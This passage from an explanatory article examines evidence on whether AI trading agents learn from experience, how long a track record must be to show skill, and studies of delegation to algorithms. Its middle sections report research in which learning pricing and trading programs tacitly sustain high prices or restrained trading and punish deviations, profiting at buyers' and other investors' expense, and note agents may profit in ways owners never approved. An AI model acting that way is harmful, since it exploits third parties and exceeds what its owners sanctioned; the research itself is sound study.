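To check that MemTrial could learn when there was something to learn, Wu and colleagues also planted twelve artificial lessons in a simulation with real prices, three of them useful, six neutral and three misleading. A useful lesson moved part of the portfolio into one asset class, which went on to do best 70% of the time. Even with useful lessons this reliable, when the lessons moved a quarter of the portfolio, MemTrial relied on its values for only 12% of decisions in the first year, rising to 91% in the tenth. By then its values had a correlation of 0.81 with the lessons' true quality, against 0.08 for outcome credit. Careful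 comparison works, but with monthly decisions it took years, and the simulated lessons kept their value throughout, which real ones may not.

### An agent that rewrites its instructions

*EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's experience to revise its whole set of written instructions. Each trading day, the agent looks up prices, searches the news and runs calculations, then divides its money among 15 large US companies and cash at the close. Every five trading days, the same language model, in a separate call, reads the agent's allocations, its reasons and the returns that followed, and rewrites the instructions. The model's weights stay fixed. In a one-month test, only about three rewrites come early enough to affect any trades.

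The main measure is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. Kim and colleagues leave out the risk-free rate because their tests are short, and they annualize the result. Their fixed agent has the same tools but keeps its original instructions.

| Month | Language model | Equal weight, bought and held | Fixed agent | EvolveTrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
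| January 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 4.21 | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| April 2025 | GPT-5-mini | −0.44 | −1.54 | −2.53 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 8.35 | 6.45 | 8.43 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.16 | −1.99 | −1.03 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 2.70 | 2.75 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.30 | 6.62 | 4.73 |

EvolveTrade beat the fixed agent in four of the six months, once very narrowly, and beat equal weight in three. Over the six months, the ratio averaged about 4.0 for equal weight, 2.9 for EvolveTrade and 2.5 for the fixed agent. Trading costs of 0.1% of the value traded don't change which agent is ahead in any month.

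The tests are very short. An annualised Sharpe ratio from 20 daily returns has a standard error of roughly √(252/20), or about 3.5, which is larger than every gap between EvolveTrade and the fixed agent in the table. The two agents own many of the same shares, so the gap between them is less noisy than either figure alone, but it is still noisy. Kim and colleagues ran each agent three times on each month and reported the averages. Averaging reduces the effect of the language model's randomness, but all three runs use the same month of market data, so it doesn't reduce the noise from testing on so few days.

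Much of that month's lead came from a single day. On 24 January the fixed agent had an average of 10.7% of its money in the chipmaker Nvidia, while EvolveTrade, whose rewritten instructions put more weight on longer-term risk and return, had 2.9%. Nvidia fell 17% on the next trading day. The fixed agent lost 1.11% that day and EvolveTrade lost 0.03%, a difference of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with a lead of 1.8 points for the whole month. The new instructions may have made EvolveTrade better at handling volatile shares, but one price fall isn't enough to establish that.

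The rewriting clearly changed the agent's behaviour. With GPT-5-mini, EvolveTrade used its calculation tool between 2.6 and 4.5 times a day, while the fixed agent used it about once. During the sharp fall of April 2025, EvolveTrade began to calculate measures of extreme loss that the fixed agent never used. It also held an average of 27% in cash, compared with the fixed agent's 17%, and the market then recovered. In April 2026, when shares rose strongly, it held 40% in cash, while the simplest fixed agent, which had no tools, held 4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that EvolveTrade may have missed part of the gains in both months because it held more cash.

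Agents did worse when they rewrote their instructions every day than when they did so every five days. Across the three GPT-5-mini months, the average Sharpe ratio was 1.92 with daily rewriting and 3.67 with rewriting every five days, while an agent that never rewrote its instructions averaged about 2.6. An agent that revises its method after each day's result is probably reacting mostly to noise.

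### The most favourable result

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain over equal weight in *AEL*. Their system learns from each result whether to favour reading full records of past trades, short summaries, or nothing, while still sometimes trying the other options. At longer intervals, the language model also writes a diagnosis of why recent decisions went wrong, which is included in the next prompts.

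The test used ten shares from seven sectors. AEL learned on 140 decision episodes, and Xu and colleagues used another 40 to choose the final settings. They then switched learning off and tested AEL on the last 28, where its Sharpe ratio was 2.13. An equal-weight portfolio scored 0.70, and a simple rule that puts more money into shares that have been rising scored 1.44. A bare version of the agent scored 1.35, and a version with memory but no diagnosis scored 1.68.

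Each step improves the result, but the gain from learning is less certain than the gain over equal weight suggests. AEL's lead over the version with plain memory is not statistically significant (p = 0.384). If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. AEL's lead over the bare agent isn't significant either (p = 0.178). These tests compare five runs of each agent on the same 28 episodes, so they don't account for luck in which period was tested. That period included one turn from a falling market to a rising one.

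Xu and colleagues also found that the agent did worse when it had more to learn at once. When it learned to select each tool, its Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.43, below that of an equal-weight portfolio. They attribute this to a shortage of data, since the 208 episodes had to cover 120 combinations of tool and share.

### When the model already knows the prices

Tests on historical prices have a further problem when the trader is a language model. If a model's training text runs up to June 2024, it includes reports of which shares soared in 2023, so the model may do well in a test on 2023 prices because it has memorized what happened. A test that uses information that wasn't available at the time of the decision has *look-ahead bias*. Hiding later prices from the model doesn't remove this bias, because the information is already in its weights.

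Wu and colleagues tested whether models remembered past returns by giving several of them only a date and asking for the returns of the main asset classes in the following month. Each model could recall the returns for months before its *knowledge cutoff*, the point where its training data ends, but hardly at all for later months. Before its cutoff, GPT-4.1-mini without memory beat equal weight on ClassAlloc by 0.08 percentage points a month, and afterwards it trailed by the same amount. The reversal is suggestive but could easily be chance (p = 0.36). When Wu and colleagues hid every date from the agent, its pre-cutoff advantage remained. The agent may have recognised the period from the prices, or its usual allocations may have suited those years.

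This bias could have helped the agents on InvestorBench, since the test ran from October 2020 to May 2021, well before GPT-4.1-mini's cutoff. They still lost to an equal-weight portfolio, which makes their poor results more credible than a favourable backtest would be. Hua and colleagues warn that leaked information can inflate the results of agents that issue trading recommendations, and that systems which learn from past successes can fit too closely to the historical period used to select them. Kim and colleagues avoided leakage by testing only on months after each model's cutoff, which is one reason their test windows are so short.

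### Tests in live markets

Live trading avoids look-ahead bias because no model can have read about prices that don't exist yet. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on live prices with pretend money from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Every four hours, the models decided whether to trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares. Each model ran with and without a memory it could search and add to.

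Memory reduced *tail losses*, the losses in the worst stretches of trading, by between 0.05 and 0.83 percentage points for all five models, but it raised returns for only two. DeepSeek's return rose from −0.12% to 1.78% and Grok's from −2.07% to 0.84%. Returns fell for GPT-5.4 (from 3.45% to 1.99%), Gemini (from 3.46% to 2.14%) and Qwen (from 6.83% to 0.33%).

With memory, all five returns lay between 0.33% and 2.14%, a much narrower range than without it. Useful lessons about risk could have narrowed the range, but so could taking smaller positions, which needs no learning. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times during the month but stored only one note, so whatever it gained came from a single rule. However, four of the five models did better relative to the memoryless accounts from 23 April onward than over the full period, as one would expect if memory takes time to become useful. The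 exception was GPT-5.4, with its one note. The test covered only one month and a few accounts, so this result is a reason to run it for longer.

Public contests between models have attracted more attention. In Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, six models each received $10,000 on 18 October 2025 to trade for 17 days without human input, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Four of the six lost money in the cryptocurrency market, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Qwen gained 22.3%. Asianet Newsable reports that DeepSeek gained 4.89% and GPT-5 lost 62.66%, and quotes Nof1's caution that the early results "may be the result of luck".

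Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in US technology shares. Eight models competed, again with $10,000 each time, and together they lost about a third of the money, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog (2025) reports Nof1's announcement that one model, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests of the season that ended in December and gained 12% on average. If these are the same contests, as the format suggests, the other seven models made a profit only twice in 28 attempts. Grok placed 158 trades under one set of instructions, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same set. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that the models trade too often, at the wrong times and with the wrong position sizes.

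Rankings have been inconsistent from one contest to the next. In a six-week live test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen again came first, with a gain of nearly 10%. But DeepSeek, second in the first Alpha Arena, came last with a loss of 15.10%, and GPT, last in Alpha Arena, roughly broke even. The blog Flat Circle, cited by Business Standard, followed 11 such arenas. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The contests provide little evidence about learning, because they compare different models rather than the same agent before and after it gains experience. They do show that most of these models started from a low level of performance.

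### Tasks with faster feedback

The same learning method can work much better outside the stock market. Xu and colleagues also tried AEL on customer-support tickets, where the agent had to send each ticket to one of eight destinations. Each ticket had its own correct answer, and no shared event made all the decisions on a given day look good or bad. A bare agent was right on 51% of tickets, AEL without its written diagnosis on 71%, and the full version on 84%. These gains are far larger than the variation between runs, which was only about three or four percentage points. A language model wrote the tickets, and real ones may be messier.

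In finance, order execution comes closest to this. A program that splits a large sale into small orders can execute some with one method and others with another within the same few minutes. The market's move then largely cancels out when the orders are compared, as it does between MemTrial's drafts. Suppose one method saves an average of 0.01% per order and the difference between two paired orders has a standard deviation of 0.2%. After 1,600 pairs, the average saving is twice its standard error. At 200 pairs a day, that takes eight trading days, whereas an agent that rebalances a portfolio monthly would need 133 years to make 1,600 decisions.

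Published evidence on how well language-model agents execute trades is limited. Hua and colleagues describe systems such as PACE, which plans the sale of a large order and adjusts the plan as new prices arrive. They find that most tests in this area use backtests, replays of past markets or dry runs. Replays are an especially weak test of execution because historical prices can't react to the program's own orders.

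Fraud detection shares the main advantage. A fall in share prices doesn't make an honest payment fraudulent, and the cardholder can often confirm by phone whether a doubtful payment was genuine. The bank can also split suspicious payments at random between its old model and a new one and compare them under the same conditions. When criminals change their methods, the bank has a good chance of noticing within weeks. A fraud detection system could therefore plausibly learn something useful from experience, though a bank can't estimate the size of the gain from the trading studies.

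Owners have no good reason yet to assume that an agent is better at choosing shares or dividing up a portfolio after a year of trading than on its first day. The evidence is a little stronger for limiting losses, where memory helped all five models in LIVEMACE, though only for a month. To check whether a particular agent has learned anything, its owner could run a copy with an empty memory on the same dates and compare the two.

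## What does a profitable record prove?

Most owners will judge their agent by what it has earned, and will never run a second copy to check whether it has learned anything. A *track record* is the series of past results by which people judge a human or machine decision-maker. A profitable one is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. It can come from luck, especially if people hear only about the winners. An agent can also make money for a while by taking risks or behaving in ways that its owner would never have approved.

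### How long a record has to be

Suppose an agent beats an index fund by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and this lead has a volatility (a standard deviation from year to year) of 10 points. The lead then has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, with the index fund taking the place of the risk-free rate because the owner would otherwise have held the fund. The standard error of the average lead is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the usual test statistic:

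t = average lead ÷ (volatility ÷ √years) = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

Statisticians often use a t of 2 as the threshold, because an agent with no advantage would get a t at least that far from zero, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. Reaching that threshold therefore takes (2 ÷ ratio)² years.

| Annual Sharpe ratio of the lead | Years until t = 2, with average luck | Years for an 80% chance of reaching t = 2 |
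|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |

The periods in the last column are longer because an agent with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of showing a t of 2 after 16 years. A lasting ratio of 0.5 would be very good for a professional fund manager, so even a very good agent could need decades to prove its skill this way.

Looking at daily results doesn't shorten the wait. A year has about 252 trading days, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller than the annual one by a factor of √252, which cancels the gain from having more observations. More trades help only if they are separate bets, because separate bets raise the annual ratio.

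Lenders can settle such questions much sooner. Suppose a bank assigns applicants at random to an old or a new scoring model, and each model approves 10,000 loans in the same year. Of the old model's loans 5% default, and of the new model's 4%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000) ≈ 0.29 percentage points

so the one-point difference is about 3.4 standard errors (z ≈ 3.4, where z plays the same role as t). Two equally good models would differ by that much less than once in a thousand such tests.

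This assumes that borrowers default independently, apart from shocks that hit both groups alike. The result depends heavily on random assignment and on using both models in the same year. If the bank had used the old model one year and the new model the next, and defaults within a year had a correlation of just 1%, z would be only about 0.3, and the bank could easily mistake a mild recession for a bad model.

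The formula for t assumes that the lead keeps the same average and volatility throughout, and that one year's result doesn't affect the next. The first assumption fails if the agent learns or its developer replaces its language model. If the model changed a year ago, a four-year record contains only one year of direct evidence about the current system. At a ratio of 1, that cuts t from 2 to 1. The older results are still some evidence if the new version resembles the old one, but measuring how much requires testing both. The full record can overstate the current system's quality, but if the system has improved, the record will understate its quality.

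An unchanged strategy can also stop working. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that hedge funds using AI outperformed other hedge funds in the early years, but their lead later shrank, even among the early adopters. An investor who chose such a fund for its early record would have been relying on a shrinking advantage.

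### The best of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 traders have no skill, so their yearly returns relative to the index are pure luck, with an average of zero and a volatility of 20%. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the best trader is expected to beat the index by about 65%, or 3.24 standard deviations (3.24 × 20%). The best of 100 such traders would be expected to beat it by about 50%, and the best of 10 by about 31%. The worst of the 1,000 would be expected to trail the index by about 65%, but that trader is unlikely to publicize the result.

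The winner's expected lead for the following year is zero, even though a single trader without skill would do as well as the winner did only about once in 1,700 years.

Published success stories come from a pool like this one, and readers don't know its size. Dean Ahrens, whose agent trades options at Public, described one trade in two options contracts on the chipmaker Micron that returned over 500%, according to the Hindustan Times. If those contracts had cost $500, that trade alone would account for half of his $5,000 gain. Colin Edsman's agents were outperforming most of the accounts he runs himself, a comparison among one person's portfolios. Both men may have good systems, but reporters look for interesting results and people who have them like to talk, so the articles would look much the same if no agent had any skill.

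Developers face the same problem when they test many versions of a strategy and keep the best. In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction, the *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which compares the winner with the best result expected from luck alone in the same number of attempts. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions on five years of data, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6. Taken alone, that gives a t of 1.6 × √5, or about 3.6. But the measured ratios of 1,000 worthless versions would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, so the best of them should reach about 3.24 × 0.45 = 1.45. The winner exceeds that by only 0.15, or a third of a standard error. Under a normal distribution, this gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of about 0.63, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. To reach 0.95, the best version would have needed a Sharpe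 ratio of about 2.2.

The full formula also adjusts for lopsided returns and for extreme gains and losses. It depends on the number of attempts, which is hard to determine. A thousand near-copies of one strategy amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries, and outsiders seldom know how many versions a developer threw away. An agent that writes and tests its own strategies could discard hundreds in a night, so its owner would need a log of all of them.

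Choosing first and counting only the results that follow is simpler. Those results can't have influenced the choice, so the selection problem disappears, but the owner has to wait the number of years shown in the table.

### Losses that have not happened yet

A strategy can have an excellent record and still lose money on average. Take one that gains 1% in most months, but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. Its expected monthly return is

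0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × (−60%) = −0.22%

The chance of getting through three years without a loss is 0.98^36, or about 48%, so nearly half of the people who use this strategy would see 36 monthly gains in a row, worth 43% in total. Their measured volatility would be zero, and because the Sharpe ratio and t both divide by volatility, they would be infinite or undefined. A single bad month after those three years would leave these people with 57% of their original money.

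Real strategies of this type include selling options that pay out only if the market crashes. The seller collects a small premium every month, like an insurer in a country that rarely has earthquakes. No formula can reveal the danger from the monthly returns, because the information isn't in them. The strategy breaks even if the monthly chance of disaster is 1 in 61, or about 1.6%. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the true chance is lower, the owner would need about 15 years without a disaster. It is much quicker to look at what the agent holds and work out what would happen if shares fell 30% tomorrow.

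An agent that learns from monthly profit makes this worse. Every quiet month raises its estimate of the strategy's value, and after three quiet years that estimate would be as wrong as the owner's. Selection adds to the problem. If 1,000 agents used the strategy, about 480 owners would have perfect three-year records to show other people.

A bubble can also make a trader's record look better than their skill justifies. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) filled a simulated market with language-model agents that traded a share always worth 14 units of cash, which is its average dividend of 0.7 per period divided by the 5% interest rate on cash. The agents based their price forecasts heavily on recent returns, and during bubbles they wrote in their reasoning about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. An agent doing this looks skilful as long as the price goes up. The agents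 also tended to sell their winners and hold on to their losers, as people often do. This makes a list of completed trades look better than the account as a whole.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Some profitable conduct is objectionable even if the profit is steady. The best-known example comes from shops rather than securities. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated sellers set prices by *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a separate estimate for every combination of situation and action. It corrects these estimates as basic reinforcement learning does, but in place of the reward it uses

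profit now + ρ × best estimate for the next situation

where ρ, a number below 1, discounts later profits. If the "situation" includes the prices charged last time, a program can learn that undercutting a rival today leads to a worse position tomorrow.

The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that this punishment sustained the high prices, and the result held when they varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

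Punishment could make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn 6 per round at high prices and 3 at low prices, while a seller who undercuts the other earns 10 in that round. Over three rounds, keeping prices high earns 18. Undercutting once and then suffering two rounds of low prices earns 10 + 3 + 3 = 16, which is less. If the rival kept its price high instead of punishing, undercutting once would earn 10 + 6 + 6 = 22.

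Later work has confirmed the high prices more firmly than the explanation for them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) rebuilt the same simulated market, trained the programs and then froze them. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had reported. But the researchers also calculated the best possible deviation against each frozen rival, and these deviations raised profit by an average of 17.5%. The punishments therefore did not make cheating unprofitable, and the programs had just not found a profitable way to cheat. When the researchers paired programs from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%. A program with an excellent record against the rival it trained with may earn much less against another.

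Programs can also arrive at high prices without any information that a rival exists. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan studied simple learners that record only their own choices and profits in *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024). If two of these learners are identical and have no randomness, they make the same choice in every round. In the example above, each then earns 6 when it charges the high price and 3 when it charges the low one, so it settles on the high price. Neither earns the 10 that comes from undercutting the other, because both always cut their prices together. In the long run, programs that kept experimenting at random never settled on high prices this way, but programs whose randomness faded sometimes did.

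*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a similar explanation for Q-learning: sellers keep prices high after they stop experimenting because they never learned how much undercutting would earn them. More experimenting seems to help there too. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude.

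*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), however, used a more modern learning method and found that programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. That is about five weeks if they reprice every minute, but 137 years if they reprice once a day. In 36% of the simulations, punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable. That figure may overstate how often punishment works, because *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found that a longer deviation can be profitable even when a one-round price cut is not.

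### Trading programs that hold back

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of how trading is organised, calls tacit collusion the leading concern about AI traders. Much of that concern comes from Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated market has two speculators who know what an asset is worth, and other participants who don't. A speculator who knows that the asset is too cheap wants to buy it, but buying pushes up the price and shrinks the profit on every unit. Let m be the gap between the asset's true value and its usual price, and λ the amount by which one unit of orders moves the price. Then

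each speculator's order when they compete = m / (3λ)

each speculator's order in a perfect cartel = m / (4λ)

If λ stays fixed, two competing speculators together close two-thirds of the gap and earn m²/(9λ) each. If they form a cartel, they close only half of it and earn m²/(8λ) each, which is 12.5% more. They make more money by trading less, so the market price reflects less of what they know.

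Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. When there was little random trading by others, the programs earned about 10% more than competitors would, roughly three-quarters of the way from competitive profits to a cartel's. They appeared to do it by punishing deviations. When the researchers moved the price with an unexpected order, a tiny move had no effect, but after a larger one the programs traded aggressively in the next period, which cut everyone's profits, and less aggressively in the period after that. The extra profit disappeared when the programs could no longer see the previous price. This is good evidence that they were using the price to monitor each other, although Dou and colleagues describe the result as only approximately stable, based on tests of small deviations. The pricing research suggests that larger deviations might be profitable.

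With a lot of random trading, the programs still earned extra profits but did not react to the push at all. Dou and colleagues trace these profits to an error in learning. If a program trades aggressively and has bad luck, it gives that strategy a low value and stops using it, so it never collects the results that would correct the mistake. If it has good luck, it keeps using the strategy, and its estimate gradually falls to the right level. Aggressive strategies have the most variable results, so the programs wrongly abandon them most often. The lender that never learns about the applicants it refuses has the same problem, but the programs' mistake is profitable because they all make it together. Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

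Real trading programs may not do this. The simulated programs all used the same algorithm with the same settings, and they took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable strategies. At one second per period, that is between three years and more than 8,000 years of US trading hours, though a firm could train its programs in a faster simulation. The real AI hedge funds in the study by Chen and colleagues had returns that moved together less than those of other hedge funds, which suggests that they don't all run the same strategy. Dou and colleagues were still revising their paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

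In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper's own abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. This is a fair point about blame, and it may matter a good deal in court, but it doesn't change whose money the extra profit came from. In the simulations with little random trading, the profit came mainly from investors who don't respond to short-term news about an asset's value, and with a lot of random trading it came from the people doing the random trading.

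Order execution, the financial task where learning from results is most likely to work, may have the same problem. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained programs in pairs. Each program had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, and selling fast pushed the price down for both. In all ten pairs, the programs learned to sell more slowly at first than competing sellers would, and both got better prices as a result.

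Koulouris and Campajola then trained a new program to exploit this restraint. It learned a different selling schedule that was more profitable as long as the other seller didn't react. When the researchers forced one of the original programs to make the first trade of that schedule, its partner sold faster over the next few periods. In every pair, this faster selling cost the deviating program more than it could have gained, while the partner did about as well as it would have without retaliating. This is stronger evidence of real punishment than the pricing studies provide, but it covers only one deviation in a market with almost no random price movement.

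The owner of such a program would see only that it sells at better prices than the old one. The gain would be real, but it might depend on the other seller using a similar program, and the buyers would be paying for it.

### Portfolios full of famous companies

With household savings, the more common worry is that an AI's good returns come from taking extra risk. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several language models for share portfolios every day starting in August 2025 and tracked the results, which avoids look-ahead bias.

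The models chose few companies, mostly large ones whose shares had been rising. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended roughly 20 assets and put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia throughout the period. Some models were even less diversified. *AI managed household portfolios*, an online summary of the study, reports that Gemini held a median of 4.5 stocks and that semiconductor companies made up an average of 40.9% of the AI portfolios. The chosen companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, and Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention was the main reason the models recommended them.

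The portfolios beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by a statistically significant 1.748 percentage points over six months. But without instructions to limit risk, they had an average *beta* of 1.6, meaning they tended to rise or fall by 1.6% when the market moved by 1%. Anyone can beat a rising market by taking more market risk, but they will usually lose more than the market when it falls.

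Carlin and colleagues therefore compared each share with a passive portfolio of companies of similar size, with similar recent returns and a similar ratio of accounting value to market price. The lead shrank to 0.644 points and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original lead had come from the type of share the models tended to pick, which an investor could have bought through a cheap fund.

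The remaining 0.644 points might be skill. Six months is far too short to rule that out, as the arithmetic for t shows, and Carlin and colleagues call their report preliminary. Trading costs are a reason for doubt, though. When Carlin and colleagues asked the models to manage a portfolio actively, the models replaced between 3.13% and 9.05% of it per day. If trading costs 0.1% of the value traded, the higher rate would cost about 2.3% of the portfolio in a year.

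The concentration also depends on what the user asks for. Some of the prompts requested a portfolio of shares that would beat an index over a year, which rules out simply holding the index. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's general advice would move people towards diversified funds, larger savings buffers and fewer shares as they age. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most of the models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution could cost up to £42,000 per £100,000 invested over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility. So the same kind of model can recommend too much risk when a saver asks for winning shares and too little when a saver asks for a plan.

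### What a fair comparison needs

A record means something only when compared with what the owner would otherwise have done, at the same risk, after the same costs and over the same period. Suppose an agent with $10,000 gains 18% before costs in a year when an index fund gains 12% and cash earns 4%. The agent's portfolio has a beta of 1.3, so an index investor who took the same market risk would have earned 4% + 1.3 × (12% − 4%) = 14.4%, ignoring the extra cost of borrowing. Adjusting for risk therefore reduces the agent's lead from 6 points to 3.6. A $20 monthly subscription to the language model takes away 2.4 points and trading costs take another 0.8, which leaves 0.4 points before any extra tax.

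The measurement period matters because owners like to start measuring on the day an agent began to do well. Both the agent and the alternative should be measured from the same date, fixed in advance. This is harder when the test uses old data. Fortune (2025) describes an "AI analyst", built by researchers at Stanford University and Boston College, that adjusted the portfolios of over 3,300 mutual funds every three months in a simulation running from 1990 to 2020. The adjusted portfolios beat the human managers at 93% of the funds. But nobody had the AI analyst in 1990, and if many investors had been using it, prices would probably have adjusted. The 3,300 funds also amount to far fewer than 3,300 separate tests, because they shared the same 30 years of markets and the same AI.

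That simulation compared the adjusted portfolio with an actively managed fund. The comparison is useful to a saver who owns such a fund and is wondering whether to let software adjust it. A saver who holds an index fund needs to know whether the adjusted portfolio beats the index fund, which it may not do even if it beats the managed fund. For someone who would otherwise trade options casually on a phone, an agent that only matches the index could be a large improvement.

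Even with a fair comparison, a short record is weak evidence. If the 0.4-point lead in the example were the agent's true average advantage, with a volatility of 10 points, it would take about 2,500 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

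## Do people defer to a machine that earns them more?

The evidence is mixed on the second link in the chain, that better results win trust. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known research on the question, found that people tended to abandon a forecasting model after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat the human alternative. In later experiments about money, people have been more willing to use the machine. But they come to rely on it slowly, often stop well short of always using it, and react mostly to recent results, which depend heavily on luck.

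### Abandoning a better forecaster

In the first of the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played a business school admissions officer who had to predict how well each student would do compared with classmates, from facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

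The participants who had seen the model at work were less confident in it and less likely to choose it. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, which had about 2,370 participants in total. The effect persisted in a study where the human alternative was another participant, a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may excuse their own choice of a slow route but stop using a satnav after it picks one.

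*Algorithm aversion* is choosing a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. It can lead to less accurate predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than people. If investors commonly rejected algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, they usually wouldn't defer to a trading agent even if it earned them more, because every agent has losing days and its owner sees all of them.

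Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human judgment. The two findings can be reconciled, because the people who preferred the algorithm had not yet seen how it performed, and in the earlier experiments the model lost support mainly among people who had seen it make errors.

### Forty share-price forecasts

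In an experiment with share prices, however, people were reluctant to use a computer's forecasts at first and became more willing with experience. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, asked 143 students to predict, in each of 40 rounds, whether a share would rise or fall. Four factors visible to the students moved the price by up to €10, and a random shock of up to €30 could then reverse the movement. A computer made its forecasts from the four factors alone and was right 70% of the time. The students knew its formula and success rate, and had to answer test questions about both before starting. A correct forecast paid 50 cents whether it came from the student or the computer, so a student who always used the computer could expect €14 and one who always guessed could expect €10.

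The students left 25.2% of the forecasts to the computer in the first five rounds, 42% in rounds 6 to 10, and 51.1% in the last five. Nearly all of the increase came in the first 20 rounds. Filiz and colleagues note that the increase follows a typical learning curve, citing T. P. Wright's aircraft study.

Only 28% of the students used the computer in the first round, before anyone had seen it make a forecast, so their early reluctance can't have been a reaction to its errors. Filiz and colleagues suspect overconfidence. The students had looked at 40 past prices, and many seem to have thought they could predict the share price, although the sequence of rises and falls was random. On average, students earned 10 cents less each time they guessed instead of using the computer. Over the whole experiment, the average student gave up about half of the €4 that delegation offered.

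After every round, participants saw how the price had moved, what they had earned so far and what they would have earned by always using the computer. An investor who overrides an agent rarely sees that last figure. Even with this feedback, participants could learn little from a few rounds. If the results are independent, someone who guesses has about a one-in-six chance of being ahead of the computer after five rounds, and about a one-in-five chance of being level with it.

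It is harder to explain why the students stopped at about half. The totals for each round would look the same whether half the students always delegated and half never did, or every student delegated half the time. The second pattern would be odd, because a 70% chance beats a 50% chance in every round, however well the last guess turned out.

### When the alternative is a fund manager

Students who can make their own forecasts may reject the computer's because they like deciding or think they are good at it. Germann and Merkle ruled out both reasons by making people choose between an algorithm and another person. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, reports that the study found no evidence of aversion and that participants focused on investment returns.

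In this experiment at the University of Mannheim, 102 students acted as investors over ten blocks of six investments. Each investment was either a bond that paid €3 or a share that paid €5 or €1. In each block the share was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of paying €5, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. Nobody knew which state it was in. The algorithm estimated this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability as evidence comes in, and picked the investment with the higher expected payment. The human fund manager was the student in each session who had scored highest on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. Before every block the investors chose either the algorithm or the fund manager, and they could watch the decisions and results of both.

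When the fees were equal, 56% of investors chose the algorithm for the first block. That share fell to 44% in the fourth and fifth blocks, then rose to 63% in the last two. The human managers were quite good, but the algorithm earned an average of €0.58 more per block.

Fees mattered much more. When one manager was at least €1 cheaper, over 80% of investors chose that manager, whether human or machine. This was usually sensible, because the algorithm earned only €0.58 more, so clients who paid €1 extra for it ended up worse off.

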